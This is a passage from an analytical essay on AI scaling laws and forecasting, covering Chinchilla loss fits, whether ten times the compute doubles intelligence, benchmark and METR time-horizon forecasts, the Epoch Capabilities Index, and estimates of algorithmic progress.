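| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10x compute | 30% | 34% |
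| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88x | 49x |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10,000x compute | 76% | 81% |

Ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third under either the original fit or the refit, though the refit makes compute look more effective. Raising both refitted exponents by one standard error makes the cut 35%, and lowering both by the same amount makes it 32%. If training compute grows 4x a year, halving the reducible loss takes about three years.

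Total loss changes much less than reducible loss, because most of it is irreducible. With the original constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is reducible. Ten times the compute, used for 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data, would lower the loss by 3.5%, to 1.85.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula without a floor and found that total loss falls as C^(−0.05), or 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. Halving the loss at that rate would take about a million times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and finds that nearly all fits without a floor give about 0.05, while the reducible loss in the Chinchilla formula falls with an exponent of about 0.154. The two exponents describe different quantities, so applying 0.05 to the reducible loss, or 0.154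 to the total, gives a badly wrong forecast.

A formula without a floor also fails eventually. Kaplan's formula, extended to a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, gives a loss of 0.9 nats, about half of DeepMind's floor. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently. But Kaplan and colleagues expected their own curve to flatten before the loss reached zero.

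### Testing the rule that ten times the compute doubles intelligence

Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's researchers thought the scaling laws behind Elon Musk's rule were holding firm. The laws can hold exactly without supporting the rule, because intelligence has no unit that could double and there is no agreed way to convert loss into it. The rule can be tested only after someone chooses a measurable quantity to stand for intelligence.

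Reducible loss is the obvious candidate for measuring intelligence, since the scaling laws predict it. If halving a model's reducible loss makes it twice as intelligent, ten times the compute makes it 1.4 times as intelligent by the original constants and 1.5 times by the refitted ones. A 10,000-fold increase makes it 4 or 5 times as intelligent, compared with 16 times under Musk's rule. The rule requires a γ of 0.301, and so α and β of about 0.6 if they are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results for simple cases that suggest exponents of one half. Even those would cut reducible loss by only 44% for each tenfold increase in compute, less than the 50% the rule requires.

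The result is worse when counted in nats removed, because each tenfold increase in compute removes fewer than the last. Starting from Chinchilla, the first increase removes 0.067 nats, the second 0.047 and the third 0.033. Musk's remark could also mean that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of intelligence, but these shrinking gains don't support that reading.

It is plausible that small reductions in loss produce large improvements in what a model can do, because loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens are easy or unpredictable whatever the model's ability, and the few that depend on a correct step of reasoning barely affect the average. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the loss on one collection of web text fell by 3.5%, while the share of MMLU questions answered wrongly fell from 40% to 32%. Averages also hide differences between kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for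 LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 255 models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, the gaps between academic subjects narrowed with scale, while regional varieties of English improved at rates that depended on how many people spoke them.

Under this reading, the rule can be checked. For it to hold, ability on some named measure would have to rise as the reducible loss to the power −1.9 with the original constants, or −1.7 with the refitted ones, and keep doing so at losses no model has yet reached. The scaling laws don't guarantee this relationship, either at losses already reached or at lower ones.

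The rule is easiest to defend if "ten times the compute" is shorthand for a new generation of models. At 5x a year, training compute takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, they contribute another factor of 4.8 over those months. The combined effect is equivalent to 48 times as much compute, close to the 49 times needed to halve the reducible loss under the refitted constants. The rule is then close to right for recent years, as long as half the reducible loss counts as twice the intelligence. But about two-fifths of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, would come from algorithms, and a developer that only increased the same model's compute tenfold would not get that part.

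### How well loss forecasts have worked

Predicting loss itself has gone much better. The best-known success is described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, it used this fit to predict the final loss, without using any results from the run. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted line.

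This required favourable conditions. OpenAI trained the small models by the same methods as GPT-4, and had built its training system to behave predictably at different scales. It measured loss on its own internal code, a large body of text outside the training data that gave less noisy results than other measures. OpenAI published neither the size of the error nor GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders cannot check how demanding the test was. The prediction also concerned a model OpenAI was already training, whereas a forecast for 2030 has to cover models whose methods and data nobody has chosen yet.

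A more open test had a similar result. Marin, a project that develops models in public, registered a forecast before training the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and was within 0.2% of the final loss. Most of the loss is an irreducible floor, but the forecast is still very good for the reducible part alone, where the error would be about 2.5% if the proportions were the same as in the refitted formula for Chinchilla.

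Even an accurate loss forecast can be of little use in judging the value of compute, because the curve is so flat. With the refitted constants, reducing Chinchilla's total loss by 1% takes 2.1 times the compute, and the same reduction at GPT-4's scale takes about 4 times. For a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the reducible part of the loss is less than 1% of the total, so no amount of compute would achieve a 1% reduction.

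Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, and looked for other curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's answer. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this gap comes from poor optimisation, since the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But better optimisation doesn't remove the gap. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

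The Chinchilla formula also fits existing runs better than it predicts larger ones. When Li and Maddison fitted it to all of DeepMind's data, it described the data well. When they fitted it only to the smaller runs and used it to predict runs with at least 50 times as much compute, it was less accurate, and its accuracy fell further as the gap grew. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes at each step, was more accurate across gaps of up to 1,000-fold. However, their largest runs used only about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/300,000 of GPT-4's compute.

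### Where the laws bend

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the scaling law a local empirical model because its slope varies with experimental conditions. The trend bent somewhat even in DeepMind's own results. When Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs separately, they got different projections, and the larger runs suggested that the best models for large compute budgets were smaller than the formula implied.

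The constants also change with the data. DeepMind's formula gave 40 billion parameters as the best model size for Gopher's compute budget. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, refitted the formula to a different collection of web text and got 70 billion. Some of that difference probably reflects DeepMind's fitting error, but a forecaster still cannot assume that constants fitted to one dataset hold for another.

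If a developer runs out of text, only the size term can keep falling, so the lowest achievable loss rises from E to E + B/D^β. With the refitted constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would remove only 52% of Chinchilla's reducible loss. A developer can reduce loss further by training on the same text several times. *DIVER-1* (2025), a paper on models of brain recordings, summarizes Muennighoff and colleagues' results as showing that repeated text is almost as useful as new text for up to about four passes, after which the returns fall sharply. Four passes over 200 trillion good tokens would supply the 800 trillion that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs.

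Newer experiments are less encouraging about heavy repetition. The 2023 formula has the benefit of each pass fade until the loss levels off. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), researchers found that after too many repetitions the loss went up. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes over the same text and measured the damage. The simplest version of their law adds a fourth term to the Chinchilla formula:

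P × R × N/U

Here R is the number of extra passes, U is the number of unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with model size because a large model can memorise a small dataset instead of learning general patterns.

The penalty for repeating data changes how a developer should use its compute. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues' full law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the model they trained that way had a loss 0.14 nats lower. They also cut the penalty by about 70% with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameter values small. Their models had at most about 2 billion parameters, so the size of the penalty for a frontier model is uncertain.

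Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, traces these failures to the form of the Chinchilla formula. The formula doesn't distinguish between the examples a model sees and the unique examples available, and it can't represent memorisation. It also predicts that loss becomes infinite as unique data shrinks towards zero, though a real model would do no worse than an uninformed guess. Bryant's replacement fixes all three problems and matches the Chinchilla formula when data is plentiful.

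A new training method can shift the curve of loss against compute without changing its slope. Diffusion language models, for example, fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds exponents similar to those of ordinary models, but the best allocation for a given amount of compute uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller model. Ten times the compute would then cut reducible loss by about the same percentage as in ordinary models, but forecasting the actual loss would require new constants.

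The scaling laws are less useful for predicting the effect of training that has a goal other than predicting text. Extra compute spent on reinforcement learning, for example, is meant to make a model better at tasks and may not lower its text-prediction error at all. The Chinchilla formula will therefore apply to less of a developer's training compute if the share spent on reinforcement learning grows.

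## From lower error to higher scores and longer tasks

Researchers can forecast a model's loss well from results at a modestly smaller scale. Forecasting its test scores is harder, because a score can stay near zero while loss falls steadily, then climb quickly and level off.

### How a steady fall in error becomes a jump in scores

Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, solves the problem with probability p^20. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about a third. If the error rate per step fell just as fast, starting from 20%, the scores would be:

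| Compute | Error per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 20% | 1% |
| 10x | 13% | 6% |
| 100x | 9% | 16% |
| 1,000x | 6% | 29% |
| 10,000x | 4% | 45% |

Each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same proportion, but the first adds 5 percentage points to the score and the last adds about 15. A researcher who tested the smallest model on 50 such problems would probably see it solve none, and would have no trend to extend. The gains shrink again with still more compute, because no score can exceed 100%.

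The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which forecasters usually write as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, m is the point where the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. The score takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. If all the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, many pairs of k and m fit about equally well, and their midpoints can differ by years.

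Multiple-choice tests add a difficulty of their own, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They ran five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they followed the calculation that leads from the model's probabilities to its score:

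1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert this back to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed answers.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

At each step they measured how closely the result followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at step 1 but only 40% at step 3. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

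The correlation weakens because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if it spreads the other 60% evenly, but wrong if it puts 50% on one wrong answer. A scaling law for the correct answer can forecast the 40%, but not how the model divides the rest. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts between wrong answers don't cancel out. Switching to the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, didn't remove it either. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question. They found that these probabilities also tend to rise with compute, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude.

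### How often researchers can predict scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often the prediction works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether scores followed a simple formula:

score = a × e^(c × x) + b

where x measures the model's error on held-out text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, did so closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

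The 39% is the share of tasks on which the formula held, not the share on which larger models did better. A task on which scores jump suddenly counts as a failure of the formula, even though the largest models do far better on it than the smallest. The result weakens the case for forecasting from small models much more than it weakens the claim that scale helps.

The fits also depended on details that a forecaster might overlook. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where three showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study, which offered fewer answer choices, and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models there covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training dataset looked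 better. Lourie and colleagues note that the two studies may share biases, and that better methods may yet make such fits reliable.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to capability across model sizes and architectures, as long as the training data stays the same. Keeping the data fixed can therefore give a developer steadier predictions when planning its next model. This is less helpful for a forecast for 2030, because developers will have changed their data many times by then.

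Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) got much better results in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by leaving loss out. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying abilities that would account for them. One factor, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. They then linked compute to these abilities, and the abilities to the score on some new task:

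S = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β × S + α)

S stands for the model's abilities, C for its training compute and σ for the S-shaped function. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability, while β and α are specific to the task. Within a family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 weaker models and forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. The forecasts were accurate even on tasks where earlier researchers had thought ability appeared suddenly and unpredictably. With enough models plotted, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse. In May 2024 they also registered forecasts for models that didn't yet exist, and those forecasts were accurate for models released by September. One of these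 models was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly 500 times as much training compute as the usual limit for models in the fit.

However, Ruan and colleagues predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. Nobody has benchmark scores for the models of 2030, so a forecaster would have to estimate their abilities from compute, using values of θ and ν for model families that developers haven't designed yet.

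A cruder check is to compare scores with compute across many models. Epoch AI reports that each tenfold increase in training compute has recently come with gains of about 14% on the GPQA science questions and 19% on a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat its predecessor GPT-4o by about 20% on the science questions and 26% on the mathematics problems. The trend would predict both gains from roughly 25 times the compute.

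### The benchmark forecasts in *AI in 2030*

For its September 2025 report, Epoch AI fitted sigmoid curves to benchmark scores over time. It chose benchmarks relevant to a field of research, kept only models that had plausibly held the record when they came out, and rescaled the scores so that 0 was chance and 1 was perfect. Epoch AI assumed normally distributed errors when calculating the 90% bands around the curves, and it warns that the true uncertainty is larger.

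Training compute doesn't appear in these fits, so a forecast that comes true is evidence that progress continued, not that compute caused it.

Epoch AI counted different kinds of results in each field. For software, it included scores that developers reported themselves, some of them obtained by private methods. For mathematics, it counted only general-purpose language models, which excluded specialised systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. On PoseBusters, which tests how well a model predicts how a small molecule attaches to a protein, it counted only results where the model wasn't given the attachment site.

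| Benchmark | Task | Forecast in 2025 | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix issues in real software projects | Solved in 2026 | No clean answer, because the benchmark is flawed |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering, about eight hours per task | Solved in 2027 | Not yet due |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics up to expert level | Solved as early as 2027 | Hardest tier saturated in September 2026 |
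| PoseBusters | Predict how molecules attach to proteins | Solved in the next few years | Not yet due |
| ProtocolQA | Answer questions about laboratory procedures | Solved by 2030 | Not yet due |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 70% when Epoch AI made its forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data, which raises scores. In September 2026 Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

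Epoch AI had noted that benchmark errors of this kind could put a perfect score out of reach, but it expected little effect on its curves because most scores were still well below any such ceiling. That was reasonable for the slope of the curve, but less so for the date on which models would "solve" the benchmark, which depends on where the ceiling is.

On FrontierMath, progress was faster than forecast. When Tier 4, its hardest set, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead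 of 50. But corrections of that size can't explain a rise from 5% to 98%. With scores so close to zero in 2025, a curve for Tier 4 alone would have been very uncertain.

An AI could solve nearly every problem in a math benchmark and still be unable to do a mathematician's job. Epoch AI warned that many FrontierMath problems have numerical answers, which a model might find by brute force without the intended reasoning. Mathematicians told the benchmark's creators that an AI able to solve it could verify calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work, while people set the direction.

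Epoch AI had no benchmark trend to extrapolate for proving substantial new theorems, and said only that AI might plausibly do this on its own before 2030. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include computer-checkable proofs, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. If the main results are correct, AI reached this level well before the end of the decade, and nobody could have forecast the date from a benchmark trend.

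Forecasts for biology are less certain than those for mathematics and software, because improving biology models often requires new laboratory data, while developers can generate practice problems in the other two fields by computer. Success on the biology benchmarks may also not carry over to realistic new data. Epoch AI cites a test on such data in which models that predict whether small molecules bind to proteins barely beat chance.

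### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Every benchmark eventually becomes too easy to separate the best models, and a new one may be too hard for any of them. By combining many benchmarks, the ECI covers a longer period. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one level of capability, and fits this formula to all the results at once:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks. Examiners use the same idea to compare pupils who sat different papers.

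The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On this scale the record has risen as follows:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

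Each figure in the last column depends on only two models, so the column is weak evidence for the steady acceleration it seems to show. Using all the record holders up to December 2025, Epoch AI found a single change of pace, around April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterward, which is 90% faster. A later fit, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So progress on the index sped up once and has been roughly steady since, including in early 2026, when Morgan Stanley expected a leap.

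Each point on the index adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of a model's odds of success on a given benchmark. If ten points take a model from 50% to 90% on some test, the next ten take it to about 99%. The same ten-point gain can therefore raise a model's score a lot on one test and very little on another.

A point is not a unit of intelligence or usefulness, and the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI could just as well have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 0 and GPT-5 a score of 20. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is a third more than GPT-4's 125.8, but that doesn't mean it is a third more capable. Nor can anyone use the index to check whether ten times the compute doubles capability. The index can show whether progress has sped up or slowed down on the kinds of tasks that the benchmarks cover, though any flaws in those benchmarks affect it too.

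### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons are easier to interpret, because they are in hours and minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR collects software and research tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they need, or estimates the time where it has no recording. Then it has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve:

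probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

A model's horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. Setting the probability to 80% in the formula gives h × 4^(−1/k), so the gap depends on k, which differs between models. In 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and about 25 minutes for 80%, a difference of more than a factor of five. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. The headline 50% record had doubled since GPT-5, but a user who needed 80% reliability had gained almost nothing. If GPT-5's curve held up to 99%, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, though a few faulty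 tasks could badly distort that figure.

METR can locate the 50% point only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Few of its tasks take people longer than 16 hours. Once a model completes nearly everything shorter than that, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Its correction in March lowered the central estimate to about 12 hours. Because it has so few long tasks, METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, whose true horizon could be 20 hours or 100.

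The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer because METR has more tasks of the right length. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that this horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months.

### What happens to time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used time horizons to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would matter. Their model has two equations:

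Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. F is whatever function turns this effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when developers use more compute for experiments (E). The exponent β accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find, and λ sets how much faster algorithms improve as E grows.

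If E grows at a constant rate, A soon grows at λ/β times that rate. The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if F is a power law. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 14.

They tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but hardly in training method. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each set of results. The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8, without better algorithms. By this measure, the gain is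 larger than in Musk's rule, under which ten times the compute doubles intelligence.

That is the best support for the rule in this literature, but it is limited. It comes from two model families, and for Qwen the researchers inferred the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. The line also levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, and correcting for this improved the fit.

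For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, as The Information reported them, in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14, a milestone three doublings after the change arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings after it arrives 42 months late. If returns to compute are also diminishing, as the levelling-off may indicate, one-week tasks are delayed by 7 years instead of 2.

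The delays depend on the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute, which could make the delays much shorter.

Horizons have already grown faster than the model's starting trend, in which they double every seven months. METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. If the record had followed the trend from August 2025, it would have reached about 7 hours in March 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that month and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. In the model, horizons can grow faster only if compute does too, so either developers increased their research compute more than outsiders know,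 or something outside the model contributed.

### Whether benchmarks miss messy work

A common objection is that real work is messier than any benchmark. Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark, so they choose problems with a clear goal and a definite answer. Epoch AI notes that almost all SWE-bench problems involve changing only one or two files, and that small changes to the wording of a question often lower a model's score. It also cites seven studies of programmers who used AI tools. Six found that the tools made programmers 20–70% faster or more productive. The seventh, which may have had the most thorough method, found that the tools made them about 20% slower.

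Those studies tested tools from 2025 or earlier, but more recent evidence shows a similar gap between doing tasks and producing results. According to MIT Sloan (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

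But scores have also risen quickly on tests closer to real work, such as the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks for messiness, based on factors such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

If that pattern holds, benchmarks overstate what models can do today but not how fast they are improving. Suppose a model's time horizon on messy work is an eighth of its horizon on METR's tasks. That is three doublings, so messy work would lag by 12 months if horizons double every four months, or by 21 months if they double every seven. A forecast for 2030 could still be useful with a delay of that length, but it would fail if the gap kept widening, for example because developers train their models mainly on tasks that a computer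 can mark.

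## Progress that does not come from larger training runs

The best models often aren't the ones with the largest training runs, so training compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest known training run grew 25-fold over roughly the same period.

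### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to continue this trend. Instead, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, though the exact amounts are uncertain. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

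In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much scores rise with pretraining compute. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. But developers had found a cheaper way to improve models.

Some progress has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more inference compute on each task.

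Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute in pretraining than in all later training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With new techniques, a developer could spend the same $2 million on a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain and get equal performance. These figures are rough, and the saving depends on the benchmark.

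OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments to do so, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 counts only the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The GPT-5 case is evidence against forecasts based on the size of a training run, but much weaker evidence against forecasts based on a developer's total compute.

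It may also have been a one-off. By one estimate, developers could scale up reinforcement learning, this later stage of training, tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the pretraining budget, it would match pretraining after eight months and could then grow only as fast as the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't yet check this prediction.

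### Effective compute

Forecasters combine better methods with more compute in a single quantity:

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute

The efficiency factor is how many times more compute the methods of a chosen base year would need to get the same result. Its growth is called algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data. If the factor triples each year while training compute grows 5x, effective compute grows 15x. Aschenbrenner does the same multiplication in logarithms when he adds orders of magnitude.

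The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from spending and 3x from algorithms. It rounds the resulting 11x down to 10x a year, which would compound to a factor of 10 billion over a decade.

The number for algorithms is the least certain of these. The 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. In 2025, Ho and a different group used scores on many benchmarks to estimate about 6x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach an existing level of capability had fallen. In February 2026, Ho reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver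 of AI progress* and added his own best guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2–50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing models, all training, 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x | 2–200x, around a forecast of 20x |
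| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | All training | 10x | 2–50x |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 3x and 60x comes from what each estimate measures. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation doesn't take anyone past the best existing model, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the better model. A catch-up rate measures how soon developers will be able to reproduce last year's best model with little compute, so a forecaster who multiplies it by the growth of the largest training runs will predict far too much progress.

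Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the method. MIRI drew a line through the most efficient models at each level of capability, with few models behind each line. The median slope gives a gain of 16x a year, and a weighted average gives 60x. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a defender of the analysis preferred the median because some of the steepest slopes depend on Grok 3. Small samples can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million.

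Statistical models avoid this but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Ho accepts that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The benchmark-based estimates may also be too high if developers have tuned their models to the tests.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of only about 1.6x a year when data and model size are held fixed. Ho suspects that most of the progress others have measured comes from better data. If so, the low figure and the higher ones can both be right.

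These differences have a large effect on forecasts. If training compute grows 5x a year, effective compute will be about 50,000 times larger after four years with efficiency gains of 3x a year, and more than 6 million times larger with gains of 10x a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

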